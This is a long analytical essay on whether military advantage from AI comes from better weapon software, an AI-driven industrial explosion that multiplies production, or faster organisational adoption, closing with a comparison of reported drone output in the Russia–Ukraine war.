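A software update that doubled the share of Russia's Shahed drones getting through air defenses would help Russia as much as doubling their production, without requiring a new factory. Armies with large stocks of weapons benefit most from such updates, so a software lead helps a country more if it already produces weapons at scale.

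Software updates can't give a drone more range or a bigger warhead, and older weapons may lack the camera or computing power to run them. Commanders also have to test each update, since a faulty one could disable every drone at once. And if one drone in ten reaches its target today, better software could multiply the hits by ten at most.

### Making long shots cheap

Software may also change how people discover new weapons. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that AI makes it worth trying ideas that will almost certainly fail, for problems that take several kinds of expertise to solve but whose answers are easy to check. One example is finding a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break many codes.

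A team of half a dozen mathematicians might have one promising idea a year and cost perhaps $1 million over that time. The Los Alamos paper estimates that AI could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each AI idea costs 30 cents, so it is better value than the mathematicians' idea even if it is three million times less likely to succeed. If each AI idea had a one-in-a-million chance of success, testing three million would cost $900,000 and have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success.

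That calculation treats the attempts as independent, but copies of the same AI would probably repeat each other's mistakes. More attempts also won't help if no working method exists. And fewer methods can be checked cheaply than it might seem. One example from Generous and colleagues is new ways to detect submarines, which someone would still have to test at sea.

They do have evidence that AI can produce sudden advances. They calculate that, at the rate of progress before 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does. As of November 2025, however, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that a country that made one would try to keep it secret.

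Discovering how to detect submarines could give a country a military advantage without mass production. The US Navy began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. A rival that learned how to find them would reduce the value of the whole fleet, and the Navy could not redesign the submarines in a year.

### How long a design lead would last

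Rivals usually copy what works. CSIS's *How to Think About Modern Warfare* recounts how Ukraine started the war with a few hundred drones and went on to make millions a year, and how Russia followed. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that Russia and others adopted the digital tools that were supposed to make mass armies obsolete, but kept investing in mass and industrial depth.

Aschenbrenner worried about copying too, because he thought security at American AI companies was so poor in 2024 that China could easily steal the key algorithms or a finished AI. He also thought China might outbuild the United States in the power supply for the largest AI data centres, since it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. His argument implies that keeping a lead in design depends partly on construction.

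Faster research would let the leader replace its designs before rivals caught up, but each new type of machine would need its own production run. If a new drone takes 12 months to reach mass production and a rival can copy it in 18, the leader has six months to use its advantage. A cyberattack or a targeting program could be ready almost at once, so the leader could use even a short lead.

The size of the gain from a better design matters as much as how long a rival takes to copy it. Under Lanchester's square law, a rival that builds three times as many weapons can cancel up to a ninefold improvement in each weapon's effectiveness, and many useful inventions are worth much less than that. Better designs can decide a war only if some of them give the leader a larger advantage than its rival can offset with numbers before copying them.

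## The case that the first to automate industry wins

A country with the best AI but few factories depends on its weapon designs staying ahead for long enough. It would depend on this less if its AI could also build and run factories, because its lead in AI would then become a lead in production, and it could have better weapons and more of them. This is the argument from an industrial explosion, in which factories and robots build more factories and robots.

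Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. Such an economy would need no defence workers, so a small country with automated industry could field more firepower than a much more populous country without it.

### Why machines don't already multiply

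Factories have long made machines, but their output doesn't grow explosively because the new machines need workers, and a country cannot manufacture workers. The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that in the past, as machines accumulated, human labour eventually limited what they could produce. Today the United States consumes about four-fifths of its output, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, a country could build the factories and the workforce together, and put most of its output into building more of both.

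Binder expects a robot workforce to follow quickly once a country has AGI, although AGI alone would not provide one. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. These machines needed a person to operate them or program every movement. An AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control, so he thinks it could operate the machines.

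That is a good argument about the hardware, but learning to control it may take a while. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to master physical work later than cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. They also point out that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI almost at once, whereas making millions of robots would take years.

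### Three stages of growth

Davidson and Hadshar, who describe their work as a rough research note, divide the growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and microphone so that an AI could watch and give advice, while other AIs reorganised the factory. They estimate that output would roughly double if every worker were as productive as the best, triple if every firm were run as well as the best firms, and double again if office workers moved into manual jobs. These gains multiply to 12, which they round to about 10 times today's output.

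This looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series that accompanies Binder's article, cites data showing that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average one. Binder attributes only a third of the gap between good and bad factories to things AI could provide, such as better management. Twice as many workers also can't make twice as many missiles unless they have twice the steel, electricity and machine tools.

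A smaller gain would still matter if one country got it first. A country with a third of its rival's industrial output would match it with a threefold gain, and would produce more than three times as much with a tenfold gain. But AI-directed labour multiplies the output of the factories and workers a country already has, so the larger country would regain its advantage once its own AI could do the same.

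In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that made parts for other machines, until the network could reproduce itself without human labour, even if no single robot could copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build things on an atomic scale. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. A fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest that robots could eventually double. This is an analogy with animals and doesn't show how to build such a machine, so most of the argument about military advantage depends on the second stage.

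### How long the first doubling would take

The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI were good enough to control the robots but the machinery were no better than today's. Both methods give about a year.

Their preferred method asks how long manufacturing takes to produce the value of its own equipment:

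doubling time = value of capital ÷ value added per year

A firm's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, so the doubling time is about 2.1 years. (The research note gives both amounts in billions and prints the formula upside down, apparently by mistake.) Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

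The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night could do the work of three people, or six if AI made it twice as productive as the average worker. In the second case, its work would be worth $240,000 a year, and if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price is based on a factory that already exists. Doubling the number of robots would eventually require new factories, which usually take one to two years to build, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to that range. They then shorten it to about a year because the manufacturer would no longer have to pay human designers and managers.

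Both methods rely on today's prices, but the value of manual work would fall as robots multiplied. The first also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturing, which would have to grow too. Davidson and Hadshar end their appendix with a looser estimate that the first doublings would probably take a few years. This is plausible for robots, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years when demand was high, but doubling the whole of industry would be a much larger task.

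### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder includes the mines and power stations. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise for war. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

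If an economy consumes nothing and doesn't trade, the output of each industry has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment. B is the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new equipment and buildings needed for every industry to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy can sustain.

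Suppose, for example, that an economy has one industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy, wears out 8 cents of equipment, and requires 70 cents of equipment to be in place. That leaves 42 cents for expansion, so g is 0.42 ÷ 0.70, or 0.6 a year. Output then doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years.

Binder gets a similar answer, roughly one year, from the real tables. He assumes that robots and AI can do every job needed for production, but that no other technology improves. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds various costs one at a time. Converting its growth rates into doubling times, in years, gives:

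| Costs included | Factories run as they do today | Factories run day and night | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Add robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Add costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Add construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Add consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The price of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes they cost $30,000 each. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the doubling time at today's working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Steel, machinery and buildings affect it more. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and he estimates that switching to solar or nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

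Production designed for robots might be faster. Part 3 of the series estimates that it would double every four to eight months, partly by bringing back older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one, which would be worthwhile if labour were almost free. In a reply to readers, Binder guessed that China could grow somewhat faster than the United States because its industry uses more labour, but he could not find reliable Chinese data.

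One reader doubted that chipmakers could double output of the most advanced chips every year. Binder was sceptical of this objection because chip production would need only a small share of the economy's equipment, though he had not investigated it in detail. The small share is not very reassuring, because an economy could have plenty of money for chip factories and still take years to get them working, and its robots would be useless without chips.

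### Starting from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already concentrates on making machines. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output today but would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from 5 to 20 percent. The country would have to build the machine tools before it could build most of the new factories.

Binder therefore finds that total output would take several years to double. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change without letting consumption fall, and treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy production doubles after 4.3 years, and again 2.3 years later, if factories run day and night, half of output goes into investment, and construction delays last half a year. Machinery and metals production doubles within months if the model leaves out construction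 delays.

Weapons production could also grow early, since it depends on machinery, metals and electronics. But missiles use resources that could have gone into building factories, and they don't add to future production. The model illustrates this tradeoff with the turnpike theorem from economics. Under this theorem, if a goal is far enough away, the quickest way to reach it is to invest in whatever makes the economy grow fastest and switch to the desired product only near the end.

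A country that wanted the largest possible arsenal in ten years would therefore build few weapons in the first several years. That would be dangerous, because its rivals could see the factories going up and would have a reason to attack before the weapons arrived. A country that armed itself as it grew would be safer but would grow more slowly. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start equal, and after two years the one that reinvests everything has twice the production of the one that reinvests half.

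### What a head start is worth

If a country starts L years before its rival and its output doubles every T years, its output relative to the rival's is multiplied by 2^(L/T). In Binder's example, a two-year lead with one-year doublings gives the first country four times the production. Under the square law for production, the rival would need weapons more than 16 times as good to win a long war. Once both countries grow at the same rate, the ratio stays constant.

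A leader that starts with less industry has to catch up first. If its rival has three times as much, the leader needs log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings to match it. If the leader's output doubles every year, a two-year lead would put it a third ahead, but a one-year lead would leave it with two-thirds of its rival's output.

| Doubling time | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a two-year lead | Time to match a rival three times as large |
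|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 2 times | 3.2 years |
| 5 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 7.9 years |
| 20 years | 1.02 times | 1.07 times | 32 years |

The final column assumes that the rival doesn't grow. The whole table also assumes that output starts doubling at full speed on the first day, which overstates the leader's advantage. In one of Binder's scenarios, with today's working hours and no construction delays, energy production reaches two, four and eight times its starting level after 4.3, 6.2 and 7.7 years. When the leader reaches eight times, a rival two years behind on the same path is at about 3.3 times, so the leader produces about 2.4 times as much energy as the rival.

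### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A fixed doubling time limits what a head start can achieve. Davidson, writing alone for Forethought, considers what would happen if the doubling time kept shrinking. More output would pay for more robots and AI, which would do more work and research, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. He represents this with an equation for output Y that starts at Y₀:

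Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

The growth rate is kY, where Y is output and k is a constant, so it rises in proportion to output. Suppose one country's economy is 50 percent larger than another's and grows by 3 percent a year, which puts it about 14 years ahead on the same path. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the other country, or over 99 percent of their combined output.

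In theory, the growth of a robot workforce could accelerate very quickly. Davidson and Hadshar use the history of falling costs in other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. Any number of doublings would then fit within six years, so something must stop the process before then.

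Growth might stop accelerating quite early because factories take time to build. Part 3 of Binder's series shows that when the doubling time approaches the time needed to build a factory, this delay largely determines the growth rate, and more productive machines help only a little.

Davidson raises further objections himself, beginning with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut off all other countries and they kept trading with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies, before it can cut the others off without being outgrown.

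Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would make up 72 percent of the world total. The comparison is loose, because Britain started with only 1 percent and took four centuries. By his figures, the United States and its main allies already produce slightly over half, but they would have to act together.

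No country is self-sufficient. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He replies that a leader with over half of world output would keep its share and, if its output doubled every year, recover in about 19 months. This answer suits peaceful competition better than war, and it assumes that every country suffers equally. A leader that lost access to chips might not be able to grow at all. Davidson also leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

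### Whether rivals could copy the leader

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed. A leader in AI would also have to stop its own companies from selling their technology abroad. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely way would be for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

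Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks copying the leader's technology would be too slow to matter. Engineers need months or years to take a foreign product apart, work out how it was made and produce their own. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere would still work at human speed, so their copies would be obsolete by the time they appeared. He also expects spies to struggle, because few people would know the important secrets.

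Davidson answered that the rivals would have AI too, and copying should be easier than inventing because the copier can study the finished product. Kokotajlo accepted that countries with equally good AI might copy almost as fast as the leader invented, but he expected an AI six months behind to be much less capable. Davidson agreed that this might hold for a time, but he thought rapid progress in AI software would eventually slow, which would let others reach a similar level. They could then catch up in industry if the industrial explosion still had many years to run.

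Binder's figures imply that it would continue for years. If production doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader only 1.4 times its rival's production, and the first doublings would take longer than a year. For Kokotajlo to be right, superintelligence would have to design industry that grows much faster than anything in the input-output tables, and get it built within months. That may be possible, but the evidence from existing factories does not support it.

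### Why many economists expect slower growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and that robots could help in any factory in the world. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey. Even in that scenario, they expected the American economy to grow by only about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate output doubles every 20 years, and a two-year lead would mean 7 percent more production. The experts surveyed disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

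Growth may be slow because production depends on "weak links". A factory that makes engines ten times faster cannot sell more cars if people still make the doors by hand. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which people do some tasks and improve at them slowly. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4 percent higher after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher after 40. Their paper is very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. They also based the model on past automation, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of an AI that could do nearly everything at once.

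*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the work will be the last weak link. Even if AI did 99 percent of the work, people would have to oversee the remaining 1 percent, and their time would limit growth.

Binder replies that workers could move to whatever tasks remained. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour, and if they had to do only one in 100, it could grow 100-fold. This is convincing for tasks that most people could learn, but much less so for specialised tasks such as certifying a missile's guidance system.

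The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, while the other side uses GDP, which includes nursing, haircuts and rent that automated factories would hardly affect. Arms production is a small part of most economies, so it could grow several times over without much effect on GDP. The weak links that matter for a war are those in weapons production, from mining to final assembly.

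In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and shortages in production. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about 50 percent by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. That caution seems right. Binder makes a good case that industry could reproduce itself quickly if robots could do all the work, but his calculation cannot show when they will be able to.

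He also gives little weight to the time firms would need to adopt the technology. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he calls a few years of delay "a rounding error". That is fair when predicting the date of an industrial explosion, but a few years could decide a race between two countries. If one country develops AGI two years before the other but takes three years longer to adopt it in its factories, its factories will be using AGI a year later than its rival's.

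## The case that adoption and organisation matter more than either

Armies can be even slower than factories to make use of a new technology. They have to train people, change their tactics, and sometimes take power away from the officers who run them. Some analysts think how well an armed force makes these changes matters more than having the best AI or the largest stockpiles.

Suppose one army has an AI system that makes a unit four times as effective, but only a tenth of its units can use it. The army as a whole becomes 30 percent more effective. Its rival has a system that only doubles a unit's effectiveness, but 60 percent of the rival's units can use it, so the rival becomes 60 percent more effective. This calculation assumes that the gains add up across units, so it does not apply to something like a cyberattack, which a small team could carry out even if the rest of the army did not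 change.

### What happened with electricity

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023) compares AI with electricity. It describes both as general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving, and bring their full benefits only after other things change. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor, and American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the light bulb.

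In their 2021 draft of *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that electricity's military effects were just as slow, and that few people foresaw them. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up distant ammunition stores and make guns obsolete. Electricity instead improved armed forces in many smaller ways, through searchlights, telephones, radio and the electrical control of naval guns. Ding and Dafoe report that even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

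The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, half a century after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Britain had a strong electrical industry, and its armed forces used civilian engineers to intercept German messages.

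Russia's military tried hard to make up for a weak industry. It paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised electrical firms, and in 1904 it pioneered jamming enemy radio in battle. But the country relied on imported transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make its own when war cut off the supply. Germany captured 100,000 men at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the knowledge to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

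Russia was poorer than Britain, so its failure might have had little to do with electricity. Ding and Dafoe test this by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few uses and needed only a small group of specialists. Russia did much better with these. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and Russia's Bars class sank eight in 1916–17. The comparison helps, but it covers only two countries, and dependence on German engines hampered Russia's submarines. Poor generalship also contributed to the defeat at Tannenberg.

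The political scientist Michael Beckley studied hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies had more effective armed forces. This finding fits the argument of Ding and Dafoe, who report it, though such countries could often afford better weapons too.

Electricity also made factories more productive, so the argument about adoption overlaps with the case for production. Ding and Dafoe's draft credits cheap electricity with the growth of Britain's aircraft industry. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end of it.

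In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter most in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support. They also think an armed force needs a wide supply of competent AI engineers more than it needs star researchers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites them for the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, but *Engines of power* does not argue this.

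They calculate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. This estimate is the weakest part of their argument. It relies on one earlier technology and on counting from the early 2010s, and they mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have produced benefits sooner.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is about which countries manage to adopt a military innovation, and *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies it to AI. According to the theory, how fast an innovation spreads and how it affects the balance of power depend on its financial cost and on how difficult it is for armed forces to adapt their organisations to it. The financial cost is higher if each unit is expensive and the technology has no commercial use.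 The organisational difficulty is greater if the innovation changes what an armed force sees as its main job, or threatens the status of its leading officers, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

Expensive innovations that fit easily into existing forces favour countries that are already rich and powerful. But innovations that require a big reorganisation can overturn the existing order, because the strongest armed forces are the most committed to the old way of fighting. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it led the world in using battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

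Horowitz saw both kinds of innovation in American military AI. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, was fairly easy to adopt because it did not threaten anyone important. The X-47B was a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The Navy chose not to develop it into an armed aircraft, and instead bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed jets.

### The tank

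Britain first used tanks on the Somme in September 1916. About a third of the 49 available broke down or got stuck before reaching the start line. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 400 tanks broke through the German trenches in a day, but the British could not follow up and lost most of the ground within three weeks. Germany built only about 20 tanks of its own during the war, and the peace treaty then banned it from having any.

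For several years Britain also led in working out how to use tanks. In 1927 the British Army formed an experimental force of tanks, motorised infantry and artillery, but soon disbanded it. Money was short, and many officers thought tanks should support the infantry or the cavalry. German officers studied the British experiments, tested tanks secretly in the Soviet Union, and formed their first three armoured divisions in 1935. Each combined tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers, and commanders used radio to direct them on the move.

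When Germany attacked France in May 1940, it had roughly 2,400 tanks, against more than 3,000 on the Allied side. Some French tanks had thicker armour than any German one. But many French tanks had no radio, and in most the commander also had to load and fire the gun. The French spread many of their tanks among infantry units, while Germany put nearly all of its tanks into ten armoured divisions and sent seven of them through the Ardennes forest. German troops crossed the river Meuse on 13 May, and their tanks reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied armies.

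Horowitz points out that Germany and the Allies both had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and attributes the German victory to a better way of combining them. That seems mostly right, although the Allies made the victory easier by sending their best mobile forces into Belgium, away from the main attack. Biddle similarly found that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects in the Gulf War.

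Germany's lead in using tanks lasted long enough to conquer France, but not to win the war. Rivals can copy a way of fighting as well as a weapon, and the Soviet and American armies learned to use tanks in large formations within a few years. Each country also built far more tanks than Germany did.

### Whether military AI will spread quickly

In 2018 Horowitz thought AI might spread quickly if companies kept driving its progress and armed forces needed much the same software as companies. Firms in other countries would copy whatever made money, and many AI researchers published their work. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it. If AI did spread quickly, being first would give a country little advantage. With AI of similar quality on every side, countries might go back to competing on the number of weapons, or on how well they used the technology.

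He also argued the opposite. Software that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian equivalent, so a rival could not simply adapt a commercial product. Even image recognition would need more protection against hacking and deception in war than in a shopping app. Classified components and the cost of computing might exclude most countries. Under these conditions, whoever adopted military AI first could keep a large advantage for some time, and the competition would be mainly between great powers.

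Both could be true, because a system for running a campaign might be much harder to copy than today's small targeting models. Horowitz left AGI outside the scope of his paper, but he thought one country was unlikely to get far enough ahead to secure its lead before others caught up.

Ding and Dafoe object that armed forces would not become equal even if they could copy AI quickly. An army that downloads a good model has not reorganised itself to use it, just as an army that buys one dynamo has not electrified. If the strongest armed forces also have the best links to civilian AI companies, AI could increase their advantage. The disagreement is partly about what counts as spreading, because software can reach another country much faster than the people who know how to use it usually can.

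### An adoption competition

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, he said that having the best technology, or having it first, matters less than finding the best way to use it. The podcast's summary calls this an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, because AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget.

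That figure is the podcast's paraphrase of Scharre, and it depends on what counts as spending on AI. It also predates the war with Iran and the 2027 budget request, so the share may have risen. Even a low share would not prove that organisation matters most, because a country could be spending too little on something decisive.

Scharre's better evidence is the structure of armies. They have squads, platoons, companies and battalions because one commander can't give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. Software could direct 10,000 drones at once, but an army that ran them through its existing chain of command would lose much of the benefit. He expects the change to take decades, partly because armed forces do not really know what works until they fight a war. Competition could speed it up, because if one side won battles by letting machines make faster decisions, its rivals might have to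 do the same before they were comfortable with it.

### Whether AGI would remove the delay

Unlike a dynamo, AGI could itself do the skilled work that adopting it requires. A country with AGI and enough computers to run it could give every battalion the equivalent of hundreds of engineers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticise racing to AGI, explain that supporters expect it to automate most or all labour and improve a society's decisions. Such an AI could also write training manuals, plan exercises and recommend which units to abolish. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that some AI systems differ from electricity because they are autonomous.

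This reply is strong when the obstacle is a shortage of skill, but weaker when people understand the technology and resist it anyway. The naval officers who opposed radio wanted to keep their authority, and a clever AI adviser would not necessarily have persuaded them to give it up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that laws, cultures and institutions take time to adjust however fast AI improves. They are writing about the dangers of AI, but promotion systems and procurement rules also take time to change.

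A government could avoid some of the resistance by creating a new force with no established officers to object. A country that was losing a war might hand decisions to AI because it had little left to lose. Commanders would still want proof that the AI's plans worked. AGI could run millions of simulated battles, but the results would only be as reliable as its assumptions about real battles.

A delay of several decades therefore looks too long for AGI, but a few years is plausible and, as with factories, could use up the leader's head start. Adoption also matters less if AI produces a single devastating weapon. Navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913, little more than a decade after the first modern submarine, because they could add submarines without changing everything else.

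Giving the same AI system to two brigades, one with many technical specialists and one with few, could test whether AI can replace missing skills. The brigade with few specialists should gain more than the other if AI supplies those skills, and less if adoption depends on people who already understand the technology.

Another useful measure would be the time between a new tool's first use and its routine use in ordinary units. If AI can reorganise institutions, that time should shrink as the AI improves, and armed forces should begin to merge headquarters and change whom they promote. If they only add better software to the same headquarters, the delay probably remains. Peacetime and wartime cases need separate comparisons, because armies at war, such as Ukraine's, can adapt quickly without AGI.

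## What drone production in the Russia–Ukraine war shows

Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year, and both have changed their designs many times since 2022. Their war is therefore the best test so far of whether an advantage comes from better drones or more of them, although most of the numbers come from the two sides themselves.

### How many drones each side makes

Estimates of drone output disagree partly because some count contracts, some count deliveries and some count factory capacity. Drones ordered one year can arrive the next, and factories can have the capacity to build more than anyone has ordered. LB.ua's *Агенція оборонних закупівель* (2025) reports that by mid-April 2025 Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency had contracts for 1.52 million drones that year and had delivered 420,000. By early July it had delivered only 23 percent of the drones on contracts signed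 in 2025, according to *DPA delivered just 23% of drones from all contracts* (2025). The share was higher in April, probably because those deliveries included drones ordered the year before.

The people who publish the figures also have different access to information. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, estimates output from outside. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on 38 anonymous interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and with Australian officials and experts. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) cites independent analysts without naming them.

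Ukrainian officials make larger claims. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's claims, and *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) covers factory capacity. *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.NEWS, 2026) quotes Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament.

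President Putin gave figures for Russia's drone production in September 2024. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, cited Ukrainian military intelligence for Russia's 2026 plan in *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*.

| Period | Country | Type | Number | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Russia | All | 140,000 | Delivered (claimed) | Putin |
| 2024 | Russia | All | 1.4 million | Planned | Putin |
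| 2024 | Ukraine | All | 1 million | Planned | Struck-Feshchenko |
| 2025 | Russia | FPV | 2 million | Produced (estimate) | Institute for the Study of War |
| 2025 | Ukraine | FPV | About 3 million | Produced (estimate) | Institute for the Study of War |
| 2025 | Ukraine | FPV | 4.5 million | Produced (claimed) | Molloy |
| 2025 | Ukraine | Air and naval | 4 million | Produced (estimate) | TechRadar |
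| 2025 | Ukraine | All, one agency | 1.52 million | Contracted by April | LB.ua |
| To April 2025 | Ukraine | All, one agency | 420,000 | Delivered | LB.ua |
| January 2026 | Ukraine | FPV | Over 8 million a year | Capacity | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| July 2026 | Ukraine | All | 10 million a year | Produced (claimed) | Struck-Feshchenko |
| 2026 | Ukraine | Air and naval | 5–6 million | Forecast | TechRadar |
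| 2026 | Ukraine | FPV | 8–9 million | Planned | UA.NEWS |
| 2026 | Russia | FPV | 7.3 million | Planned | *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* |

Zelensky's 10 million and the analysts' 5 to 6 million could both be honest figures. He was describing a yearly rate in July, while they were forecasting the total for 2026. Because output was rising, this difference explains part of the gap, but not all of it. If output had started the year at a yearly rate of 4 million, climbed steadily to 10 million by mid-July and stayed there, the total for 2026 would still be about 8.4 million. Zelensky's figure is close to what the factories could make if they had enough orders, so it may describe capacity rather than actual output.

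The number of flights gives a rough check on production figures. Ukraine reported nearly 357,000 drone missions in April 2026, a rate of about 4.3 million a year. If every mission used up a drone, and a quarter of all drones were too faulty to take off, Ukraine would need about 5.7 million drones a year. Its real needs were lower, because many of those missions used reconnaissance drones that came back. Production could have risen a lot after April, and some drones go into storage, but 5 to 6 million a year looks closer to what reached the front.

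Russia's plan to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 is more than three and a half times ISW's estimate of its 2025 production. Syrskyi also reported a plan for 7.8 million drone warheads, which is at least consistent with the drone target. These reports are Ukrainian intelligence about an enemy's intentions, however, and do not show that Russia built the drones.

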